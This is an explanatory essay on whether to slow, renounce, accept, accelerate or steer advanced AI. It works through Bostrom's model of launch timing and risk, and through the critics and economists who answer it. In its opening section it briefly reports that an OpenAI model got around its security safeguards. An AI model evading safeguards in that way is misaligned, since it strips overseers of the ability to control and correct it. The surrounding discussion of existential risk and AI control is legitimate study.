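# Whether to slow, avoid or accept advanced AI, and the case for living in the present

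## The question and the possible answers

The dispute over advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is about whether people should build machines that match or exceed human intelligence and, if so, how soon. According to *The Problem* (2024), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the leading AI companies say openly that they aim to build AI that can do anything a human can do. The institute is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of such machines, and its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the leading companies, is more hopeful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he expects great gains in medicine, science and the reduction of poverty, along with serious risks.

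If advanced AI may kill everyone or transform everything, why build it instead of continuing to live as people do now? H.F., a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, asked almost the same question and thought that the surest protection against a hostile AI is never to invent one.

People reject the suggestion for different reasons. Some think a world without advanced AI is itself deadly. The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and that advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Others doubt that anyone could stop the whole world from building it. Amodei argues that careful builders can make the risk very small, which would remove much of the reason to abstain.

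The question has become pressing because AI capabilities advanced quickly in 2026 and developers have begun to hold work back. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because its staff now use AI to develop AI. The estimate is rough. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published report. OpenAI's own figures, reported by the Russian site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), show its coding agents completing 46% of research tasks that would take a person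 two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models do worse at work that calls for judgment. In one test in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that performance on real work is falling further behind the forecasts. Even so, Anthropic has put off training its next model until January at the earliest, and OpenAI held back the training of its most powerful models in September after one of them got around its security safeguards, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

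### Basic concepts

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. One such system could draft a contract, find the fault in a payroll program and plan a chemistry experiment, each as competently as the person who does it now. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Chess programs are already that much better than every grandmaster, but only at chess. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in medicine, military strategy and AI research. Some people expect AGI and superintelligence to arrive close together because a system that outdoes people at AI research could build better versions of itself without human guidance, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Bostrom doesn't draw a sharp line between AGI and superintelligence because his argument works the same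 way wherever the line falls.

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term refers to AI's effects rather than the intelligence of any one machine. Narrow systems that together ran most farms, factories and laboratories would be transformative even if none could hold a conversation, but an AGI that its makers never used would not be.

*Existential risk* is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Even a plague that killed half of humanity would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be one, even if it killed no one. People who fear advanced AI usually worry both that machines might destroy humanity and that people might survive but have no further say in what happens to them.

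How bad extinction would be depends on whose good counts. On the *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this dispute means people already alive. On the *impersonal view*, the good of people who may or may not come to exist counts too. Suppose that everyone on Earth died painlessly tonight. The person-affecting view counts the loss of some eight billion lives cut short. The impersonal view also counts the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born later, perhaps over millions of years, which could be far greater. The outcome is bad on both views, but they differ on how much safety is worth waiting for, because a person who weighs only the living will care a great deal about how many of them die during the wait. Bostrom makes the same division, with the individual's own chance of dying standing out on the person-affecting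 view and existential risk being central on the impersonal view.

### Five answers

*Renouncing* advanced AI means deciding never to build it. The decision may cover only superintelligence, or AGI too, and it can still allow narrower tools. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the newsletter writer Zvi reaches this position by elimination. "Handoverism" is his word for planning to let AIs take charge. Every alternative he knows of seems to him at least as doomed, except not building superintelligent AI. He would welcome a better plan, so his renunciation is provisional.

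Strict renunciation is rarer than calls for bans suggest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known case against building superintelligence, want a worldwide ban under a treaty with no end date. Yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it eventually, presumably after a very long delay. By the definitions used here, their position is therefore the most extreme form of slowing AI rather than renunciation.

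To *slow* advanced AI is to make it arrive later than it otherwise would. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes three forms of slowing. Progress in general may slow, for example because funding falls. Researchers and money may move from work that leads more directly to danger to work that does not. Or developers may halt a category of work until they are highly confident that it is safe. A *pause*, a temporary halt to developing or deploying more capable AI, is an example of the third form. Grace observes that such a halt could become permanent if the systems turned out to be inherently unsafe, at which point slowing becomes renunciation. The means she lists are mostly mundane, such as scientists choosing other projects, laboratories agreeing in advance when to stop, journals withholding dangerous details, and governments restricting the supply of computing hardware.

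Those who *accept advanced AI as unavoidable* think that it will come whatever anyone prefers, and that the sensible course is to prepare for it. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three of OpenAI's founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, took this position. It argued that stopping superintelligence would be risky and difficult because the benefits are so large, the cost of building it falls each year and the number of builders keeps growing. Stopping it, the paper said, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. Unlike the other answers, acceptance is a belief about what is possible, and a person can hold it without enthusiasm for advanced AI. H.F., for example, came to doubt that a long pause was feasible, but that doubt did not require finding a world with AGI more attractive.

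To *accelerate* is to want advanced AI sooner than it would otherwise arrive, and to act on that wish. The usual reason is medical. If superintelligence can cure diseases and reverse ageing, then during each year of delay people die whom it would have saved. Some people also argue that faster work now makes later progress smoother and therefore safer. Grace reports this argument but disagrees with much of the case against slowing. Bostrom comes close to supporting acceleration when he argues that people alive today can expect longer lives if someone develops superintelligence reasonably soon. Under many of his assumptions, though, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

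To *steer* is to influence what kind of AI people build, who builds it and under what safeguards, regardless of when it is built. Amodei argues that the odds of disaster are variable and depend on how carefully a developer trains a model, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. For him the question is therefore how to build AI as well as whether to. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes another way to steer, a shared ceiling on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The ceiling could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. For now the proposal is closer to a statement of intent than to a rule because, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it does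 not settle where the first limit should lie, who would check that laboratories keep to it, or what would happen to one that did not.

Few people hold only one of these answers. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but he also wants the field to slow down enough to steer safely. His five principles for legislation include risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies to help with steering, along with limits on recursive self-improvement and on the pace of the most advanced work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also shifted somewhat. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a November 2026 post in which he wrote, "I love technological acceleration, but I love people more". He and Greg Brockman, the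 company's president, now say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control of the future. In 2023 they had set renunciation aside as close to impracticable. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, because a company can promise to abstain under some condition and still doubt that its rivals would, but the new statement makes renunciation at least conceivable for OpenAI.

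The answers can be combined because they address different questions. Renouncing, slowing and accelerating are about when advanced AI arrives, with renunciation meaning never. Acceptance is about whether anyone can choose the date, and steering is about what kind of AI arrives. An argument that defeats one answer may therefore not defeat a similar one. If no ban could last forever, strict renunciation would fail, but a five-year delay might still be possible and worth having. Grace thinks people in the field often miss this and reason as though a delay that cannot be permanent would achieve nothing.

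### Four meanings of "focus on the present"

Someone tired of the subject may say that people should focus on the present. This can mean at least four things, and people often switch from one meaning to another.

Living in the present may mean putting the interests of people now alive first. This is the person-affecting view, which limits whose good counts but not how far in the future that good can be. A five-year-old alive today might benefit in 2090 from a medicine nobody has thought of yet. On this view, that benefit counts in full because the child already exists, while a benefit to the child's grandchildren, who don't exist yet, doesn't count.

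It may also express a preference for sooner over later benefits. Bostrom uses the economists' term "pure time preference" for caring less about something merely because it comes later. He separates this from the risk of dying before a benefit arrives, which his calculations already include as the *mortality hazard*, the chance per year that a living person dies. Economists express the preference as a *discount rate*, the yearly percentage by which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. At 3% a year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, a year of life a century from now is worth about one twentieth of a year of life today. The discount applies to the five-year-old's medicine as much as to anyone else's, so a person can put the living first without having any time preference.

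Someone may instead be attached to the present way of life. They may want children to go on learning from human teachers, and people to go on growing old among their families, even if machines could arrange matters better by some measure. Philosophers call the general attitude *value conservatism*, the view that valuable things that already exist deserve to be kept even when something better could replace them. A value conservative may want these things for people who will live in a thousand years, and so may care about the far future more than most people do.

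Finally, focusing on the present can mean paying attention to what one is doing now. Someone cooking supper for friends lives in the present in this sense if she is thinking about the food and the conversation rather than next month's deadlines. Living this way doesn't involve ranking outcomes or giving one generation more weight than another, and an engineer at an AI company could do it too.

A person can care about the present in several ways at once, and these may favour different speeds of AI development. A seventy-year-old with a failing heart may want new medicine as soon as possible, which is a reason to hurry AI along. She may also dread what the AI that discovers it would do to the trade she taught her children, which is a reason to hold AI off. Paying attention to the day in front of her, a third way of caring about the present, may not favour any speed.

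## What waiting costs the people alive today

For a seventy-year-old with a failing heart, any year without better medicine may be the last. Everyone else faces a milder version of the same problem, and much of the case for hurrying advanced AI starts from that fact. In a working paper released early in 2026, Bostrom supposes that the people now alive want only to live as long and as well as possible, and calculates how great a risk of extinction they should accept for superintelligent medicine and how long they should wait for that risk to fall. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, describes the paper as a case for pursuing superintelligence despite a non-zero chance that it kills the species. This understates Bostrom's result, since under some of his assumptions launching is the better choice for these people even when extinction is more likely than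 survival.

### Surgery rather than roulette

Bostrom argues that abstaining from superintelligence isn't safe. He objects to the comparison, sometimes made by people who fear superintelligence, between building it and playing Russian roulette, where a player who puts the gun down goes home unharmed. The 170,000 daily deaths add up to about 62 million a year, and without some great change in medicine nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century.

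He prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease. Without treatment she can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal heart attack. A bypass operation could kill her, but if it succeeds she gains many years in better health. She would want to know how dangerous the operation is, whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available and how good her life would be afterwards. Her decision would also depend on how much risk she is willing to take and how much she cares about distant years. The models include a counterpart to each of these considerations.

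The comparison is imperfect because a patient risks only her own life, while launching superintelligence risks everyone's and could end the human race. Bostrom deliberately sets future generations aside because he takes the person-affecting view throughout the paper. He also treats the launch as a single event after which either everyone dies at once or everyone lives much longer. Real deployment would be more gradual, though he thinks the same trade-offs would apply.

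### Launching now or never

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes the average person would live 40 more years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Someone who faced that risk every year would live for another 1,400 years or so on average.

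If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life and abstaining gives 40. Launching therefore raises life expectancy whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 97%, the average is 42 years, two more than with abstaining.

The general condition is:

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch and m₁ the hazard after a successful one. Life expectancy under a constant hazard is 1 divided by the hazard, so a life expectancy of 40 years makes m₀ 1/40 a year, and one of 1,400 years makes m₁ 1/1,400. The weights q₀ and q₁ express how good a year of life is before and after the launch. If life is equally good in both periods, the weights cancel out and the limit is 97%, which rises only to 98.6% if later life is twice as good.

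The length of the added life matters much more. If superintelligence gave people 20 extra years instead of 1,360, perhaps because ageing proved harder to cure than disease, the limit would be 33%. It would be 67% if all the years after the launch were also twice as good. So even this smaller gain would justify a risk that most people would find alarming, if the only alternative were never having superintelligence.

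### Choosing a date

Nobody faces a choice between today and never. Safety research may make a later launch less dangerous, but people die while they wait for it. In his timing model Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe starts at some level p₀ and falls by a constant fraction *g* each year, which is the rate of *safety progress*. With progress of 5% a year, a 50% risk becomes 47.5% after one year and about 45% after two. The formulas use the equivalent continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − *g*), which is about 0.051 for 5%. If the launch comes after *t* years, a person alive today can expect to live for

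E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁

more years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that would follow.

The best launch date depends on how much expected life each person gains and loses from another year of waiting. If the risk is 50% and a year of progress removes 5% of it, waiting that year lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. Each point is worth 14 years of expected life, so the added safety is worth 35 years per person, and the year itself adds one more. But each person also has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during the year and missing an even chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years. Waiting is clearly worthwhile in this case. If the risk is only 20%, each person gains about 15 years by waiting and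 loses 28, so it is better to launch at once.

The gains and costs balance when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

which is about 32% in this example. From a starting risk of 50%, the risk takes about 8.8 years to fall that far. Someone who waits for that moment has a life expectancy of about 774 years, against 700 for launching immediately. From a starting risk of 20%, an immediate launch gives 1,120 years. A ten-year wait would cut the risk to 12%, but the average would drop to about 969 years because more than a fifth of the population would die in the meantime.

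A reader who rebuilt the model reported a small error in the paper's table of waiting times. The figures below come directly from the formula.

| Safety progress per year | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 8.8 years | 18.0 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
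| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The optimal wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If progress is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Haggstrom notes in *full speed ahead* that launching immediately is optimal in some of the paper's cases even when the risk of death is as high as 95%. In this version of the model, that happens only if safety research achieves practically nothing. Progress of even 0.1% a year lowers the threshold for immediate launch to about 93%, and someone starting from 95% should then wait about 17 years. Launching at 95% also depends on the belief that surviving would bring 1,400 years of life.

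A more serious weakness is that the model overstates the death rate. A hazard of 1/40 means that 2.5% of the population dies each year, but 170,000 deaths a day among some eight billion people is about 0.8% a year. The figures differ because a constant hazard spreads deaths evenly over a lifetime, while real deaths cluster in old age. The formula for the threshold still holds if it uses the hazard at the time of the decision, and a hazard of 0.8% gives a threshold of about 12% instead of 32%. The threshold would rise again as the present population aged, so the full correction is smaller than this suggests. Still, the acceptable wait for people alive today in the worked example is noticeably longer than 8.8 years.

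### Discounting, quality of life and caution

The basic model gives a year of life in the thirty-first century as much weight as next year. It also leaves out any improvement in the quality of life and assumes that people are willing to take risks for a higher average outcome. Bostrom relaxes these assumptions one after another. The table shows how this changes the results of the worked example, which has a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year.

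| Assumptions | Risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting, equal quality of life | 32% | 8.8 years |
| No discounting, later life twice as good | 32% | 8.5 years |
| 3% discount rate, equal quality of life | 23% | 15.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, later life twice as good | 37% | 5.7 years |
| The same, with moderate risk aversion | 31% | about 9 years |

A discount rate, ρ, adds a term to the threshold's denominator, so the threshold becomes (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + ρ + r). Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the longer life lies centuries away. To someone who discounts at 3% a year, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of present life, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the ordinary one, rather than 35 times as much. In the choice between now and never, the highest acceptable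 risk falls from 97% to 44%.

The discount rate affects the length of the wait most when safety research is slow. With progress of 1% a year and a starting risk of 50%, the tables in Bostrom's appendix give a wait of 3 years at a discount rate of 1.5%, 29 years at 3% and 56 years at 5%. With progress of 10% a year, the same change in the discount rate adds only about two years. Anyone drawing a practical conclusion from the model therefore has to decide how much to value the distant future and guess how productive safety research will be.

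If life will be better after the launch, the best launch date is earlier. The effect is tiny without discounting, because the 1,400 years after the launch already far outweigh the years before it, but it is large with discounting. It also reverses the effect of impatience, which then favors an earlier launch instead of a later one. An impatient person who expects life after the launch to be much like life now mostly fears losing the next few decades, so she waits for more safety. If she expects life to be twice as good, she also minds spending those decades at the lower quality of life, so she prefers to launch sooner.

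At a 3% discount rate and 5% progress, no improvement in quality of life, however great, raises the threshold above about 52%. Someone starting from an 80% risk would still wait about eight and a half years for paradise, because during those years the odds of reaching it improve faster than its value declines.

Few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom represents this reluctance by giving each additional year of life less value than the one before. He uses the function u(x) = x^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), where *x* is a person's total of discounted, quality-adjusted years and γ measures aversion to risk. Studies of how people value length of life suggest a γ between about 0.15 and 0.35, and he takes 0.26 as typical. A person with that γ would want at least a 60% chance of heads before flipping the coin.

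This makes the last person in the table more careful, but she would still launch at a risk of nearly one in three. The estimate is a doubtful fit for this case because the studies measured how people value years of their own lives. Someone who would accept a given risk in an operation might refuse it if her children had to take it too.

The brief pause that Bostrom favours once AGI exists comes from later models, in which safety progress speeds up at that point.

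### The old, the young and the worse off

The formula uses an average mortality hazard, but individuals can substitute their own. An eighty-year-old with ten years left has about a one-in-ten chance of dying each year. At 5% progress her threshold is 66%, so if the risk were 50% she would want to launch today. A twenty-year-old with sixty years left has a threshold of 23% and would wait nearly fifteen years. By then the older woman would have less than a one-in-four chance of being alive.

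Young people have reason to wait even longer than this comparison suggests. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country already has the low mortality that the model assumes for everyone after a successful launch. Superintelligent medicine could add almost nothing to her chance of surviving the next few years, while each year of safety research would improve her odds of surviving the launch. She may still want an earlier launch if she is poor or in pain, or if she expects life afterwards to be far better. Illness and hardship, like age, generally strengthen the case for launching sooner, because people who suffer now have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

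Many policy analysts hold a *prioritarian* view, on which a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this strengthens the case for speed. If the sick, the old and the poor would prefer an earlier launch and their interests carry extra weight, the best date for society is earlier. He finds that the argument holds for poor countries even though their populations are young. Life expectancy at birth can be over 25 years lower in the poorest nations than in the richest. The gap is smaller when one compares the years remaining to people of all ages, but people in the poorest nations still have fewer years left.

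Much depends on who counts as badly off. The old deserve priority if the badly off are those with the fewest years left, and the young do if they are those who have lived the least so far. Bostrom rejects years lived so far as a measure. In his example, a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have the same genetic disease, which will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. He finds it implausible that the ten-year-old has the stronger claim just because he has lived less. Total length of life seems to him a better measure. In rich countries it also favours an early launch, because today's children can expect decades of ordinary medical progress that their grandparents missed. He also rejects the view that a life is full at about seventy, a view that would favour waiting.

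All these comparisons rank people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If a failed launch killed everyone, some people, such as a child who died at five, would be worse off than almost anyone in that ranking. A prioritarian who considers how lives actually turn out, as well as what people could expect beforehand, should give that child's loss extra weight. She would therefore accept less risk at launch than Bostrom's argument implies, so concern for the worse off may not favour speed.

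People also care about one another, which makes the conflict between generations less clear-cut. A grandmother may accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, and a student may want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

### Objections

The now-or-never model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom allows for this in a footnote, where he defines the risk more generally as the share of humanity expected to die at the launch. In the online discussion of the paper, one critic imagined an offer to kill 97 of every 100 people tonight and let the other three live for 1,400 years. The average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42, so by this measure the offer is worth taking, though almost everyone would call it monstrous. The critic added that the gamble on superintelligence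 is worse than this offer for anyone who cares about later generations, because the surviving 3% could rebuild, but nobody could after extinction.

Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only under what conditions life expectancy would rise, and that he had not called such a risk acceptable. He thought there might also be a moral difference between letting technology develop and killing people by lottery. A lottery also leaves some people dead and others with enormously long lives, and many people regard such inequality as bad in itself.

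He is right about what the figure shows, but the objection applies at lower risks too. In the worked example, the launch happens at a risk of 32%, which by the same measure equals the certain death of about 2.5 billion people. The distinction between killing and letting technology develop is also weak, since somebody has to decide to launch. The point about inequality is more persuasive. It gives people a reason to prefer a shared gamble to a massacre, but it doesn't make a one-in-three chance of extinction attractive.

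The model assumes that everyone would receive the longer lives. Suppose instead that a successful launch gave 1,400 years to one person in ten and left the rest with their present 40. The average would still rise at any risk below about 77%, but nine people in ten would risk death and gain nothing. The model also treats immediate death as the worst outcome. Several critics feared that a powerful AI, or the people who controlled it, might do worse things to the survivors than kill them. The calculation leaves out this possibility, which would make haste less attractive.

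Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned like this. Suppose a medieval alchemist had an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. If people then had 40 years left on average, they should drink it under the now-or-never model. Under the timing model, if work on the recipe cut the risk by 5% a year, they should wait about 21 years and then drink it at a risk of 32%. Either way, they would have risked all later history, including the existence of everyone now alive, to extend their own lives.

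Bostrom replied that he had worked out the implications of one moral view, which he doesn't accept as the whole truth but which may deserve some weight alongside others. He had explored the impersonal view in earlier papers. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is content. That seems right, and it is a problem even for someone who counts only the wishes of the living. Most living people want their children to have a future and humanity to go on, and a calculation based on the length and quality of their own lives leaves those wishes out.

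Even limited concern for later generations lengthens the acceptable wait considerably. If people would give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for those who come after them, they could wait about 22 years instead of 8.8 in the worked example, and the risk at launch would fall from 32% to 16%. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had already described a similar conflict. In its model, a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while actors who cared about their own survival should accept still greater risks.

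Under the model, the launch is not postponed for ever unless the risk starts above the threshold and never falls. Some readers mistakenly argued that if the best wait is three years today, it will be another three years next year, because the people alive then will again have 40 years left on average. But the risk keeps falling towards the threshold, which stays fixed because it depends on mortality and the rate of safety progress, and the model holds both constant. In the worked example, the risk after one year is 47.5% and the remaining wait is 7.8 years.

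Real people might still procrastinate. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps finding reasons to stay on the bank for another minute. He adds that the decision-makers may always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group of leaders has its own reasons to put off the launch. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but a single dominant company or an international body might be able to keep postponing.

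### Other ways to keep people alive

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky call the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it a false dichotomy. They expect a hurried superintelligence to kill the people it was meant to save. For the sick and dying, they recommend ordinary research on treatments such as gene therapy and cancer vaccines, with help from AI systems that do only medical work. They also recommend brain preservation after the heart stops, in the hope that later medicine can restore the person. They argue that an AI capable of making people immortal could almost certainly revive someone from a well-preserved brain.

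They disagree with Bostrom partly about the size of the risk. If the risk were 99%, launching now would also be the wrong choice in his simplest model, and in the timing model, with progress of 5% a year, the best wait would be about 22 years. But the proposal matters even to someone less pessimistic, because it reduces what people lose by waiting. If everyone who died during the wait had an even chance of being revived after a successful launch, the best wait in the worked example, which starts with a 50% risk, would grow from 8.8 years to about 25. The risk at launch would fall from 32% to about 14%.

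Conventional medicine could have a similar effect. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that, without AGI, the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. They could then delay the launch for 50 years and face less risk of death than they would in ten years at present rates. One critic complained that the paper never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change the result more than many refinements that Bostrom models in detail. The omission matters most for people in their twenties and thirties, who could benefit from a treatment that arrived decades from now.

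In the discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in preserving brains or treating ageing would justify a longer wait. He thought it quite possible that existing methods already preserve brains well enough, and have for decades, yet almost nobody uses them. Research on ageing has moved slowly, though AI systems short of superintelligence might speed it up. Low uptake of brain preservation matters when the calculation covers the whole population, because a 50% chance of revival would save few people if hardly anyone had their brain preserved. It matters less for an individual, since someone who has arranged preservation and thinks it will probably work has little personal reason to hurry the development of advanced AI.

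## What delay costs or saves over the long run

Bostrom's calculations for the people now alive leave out everyone who might live after them. He had included those later people more than twenty years earlier in *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), where he asked what is lost for each year that humanity puts off advanced technology and the settlement of space. He found that the loss was enormous, yet concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Many people who want to delay AI still start from that argument.

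### The lives that delay prevents

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and contains about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could support 10²⁵ simulated people and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each of them lives for a century, every century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he also gives an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star. By that estimate, each second of delay still prevents more than ten trillion lives.

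Bostrom argues that whether humanity settles space matters much more than when, even though bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than any charity could. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled supercluster stayed equally valuable for a billion years, arriving ten million years late would lose 1% of the total value. Adding one percentage point to the risk that humanity never arrives would lose at least as much on average. He therefore considers a one-point reduction in existential risk worth a delay of more than ten million years, and advises utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, to minimise existential risk.

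In the worked example from his later work on people now alive, with a 50% risk, another year of waiting was worthwhile only if it cut the risk by a little over one percentage point. If all future lives count, a cut of about one part in a billion is enough.

The argument assumes that the additional lives would be worth living, that well-being adds up across people, and that later lives count for about as much as earlier ones. Bostrom thinks the argument could still hold if the future is discounted somewhat, but it would fail at an ordinary discount rate. At 1% a year, arriving one year late loses about 1% of the value, so reducing risk by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay instead of ten million. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss if humanity never spreads through space, whereas Bostrom meant the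 loss from spreading late.

The long-run case for or against delaying AI depends on how the speed of progress affects humanity's chance of survival. The argument does not show that delay makes humanity safer, and the same reasoning would count against a year's delay if that delay raised the chance of catastrophe by more than a tiny amount.

### Does progress bring the end closer?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) considers this question for progress in general. Suppose science, the economy, institutions and morals all moved one year ahead of where they would otherwise have been. Economists usually count this as a lasting gain, because life would be better in every later year. Ord points out that this reasoning leaves out how humanity's history ends.

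Imagine a world with five years left, in which the quality of life starts at 1 and rises by one point a year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal progress | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| One year ahead, end date fixed | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year sooner | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 14 |

If the end date is fixed, people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 6. If the end also comes earlier, they skip the same year and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer song.

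An asteroid or the death of the sun would come at a fixed time, while a nuclear war or the exhaustion of some vital resource would probably come sooner if everything else did. People lose the skipped year either way and gain the extra final year only if the date is fixed. For someone who doesn't know which kind of ending to expect, an advance in this example is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is above one in six. Ord observes that a 10% chance would be enough if the final years were ten times as good as the present ones. He thinks this may rescue the case for progress, and he doesn't claim that progress is bad.

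An AI that would kill everyone whenever people built it would be an ending of the second kind. Delaying it by a year would give humanity one more year at the present quality of life. But Ord's example moves everything forward together, including safety research and the institutions that govern technology, so it doesn't capture how delaying AI alone would give them time to catch up.

### Getting through a dangerous period

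A danger may also last only as long as humanity stays at a particular level of technology. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), which calls such a danger a *state risk*, builds much of its economic model on it. Suppose that people can engineer plagues but can't yet stop them, and that this gives humanity a 0.1% chance of destruction each year. If this stage lasts 400 years, humanity has about a 67% chance of surviving it. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 200 years and the chance is 82%. If progress stops there for good, the chance of survival keeps falling toward zero. Faster progress may therefore improve humanity's odds in the long run even if it makes the next decade more dangerous.

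This works only if a safer stage lies ahead. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect one. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Risk first rises with technology and later falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve because pollution rises and falls in a similar way in some models of economic growth. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people grow richer.

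Speed has a modest benefit in their own simulation. The annual risk today is 0.1%, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Suddenly advancing all technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity skips ten years of that small annual risk. By the same reasoning, spending ten extra years at today's level of technology would lower the chance by about 0.65 points. If those ten years made humanity even one point more likely to survive the arrival of superintelligence, the delay would be worth it.

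Superintelligence also fits the state-risk model poorly, because the moment people fear most is the launch. *Transition risk* is the danger that comes from moving to a new level of technology. Speed does not change the total risk if each new technology is equally dangerous whether it arrives early or late, but it raises the total if hurrying makes each step more dangerous. For example, if doubling the pace quadrupled the danger per year, the total would double, because humanity would face that danger for half as long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed can raise or lower transition risk, although they find that good policy makes a reduction more likely.

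*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction to AI companies. Slowing down spreads the same advances over more months, so people are exposed for longer to the AI systems already in use, while each new advance remains just as dangerous. The extra time is worthwhile only if safety researchers use it to develop protections.

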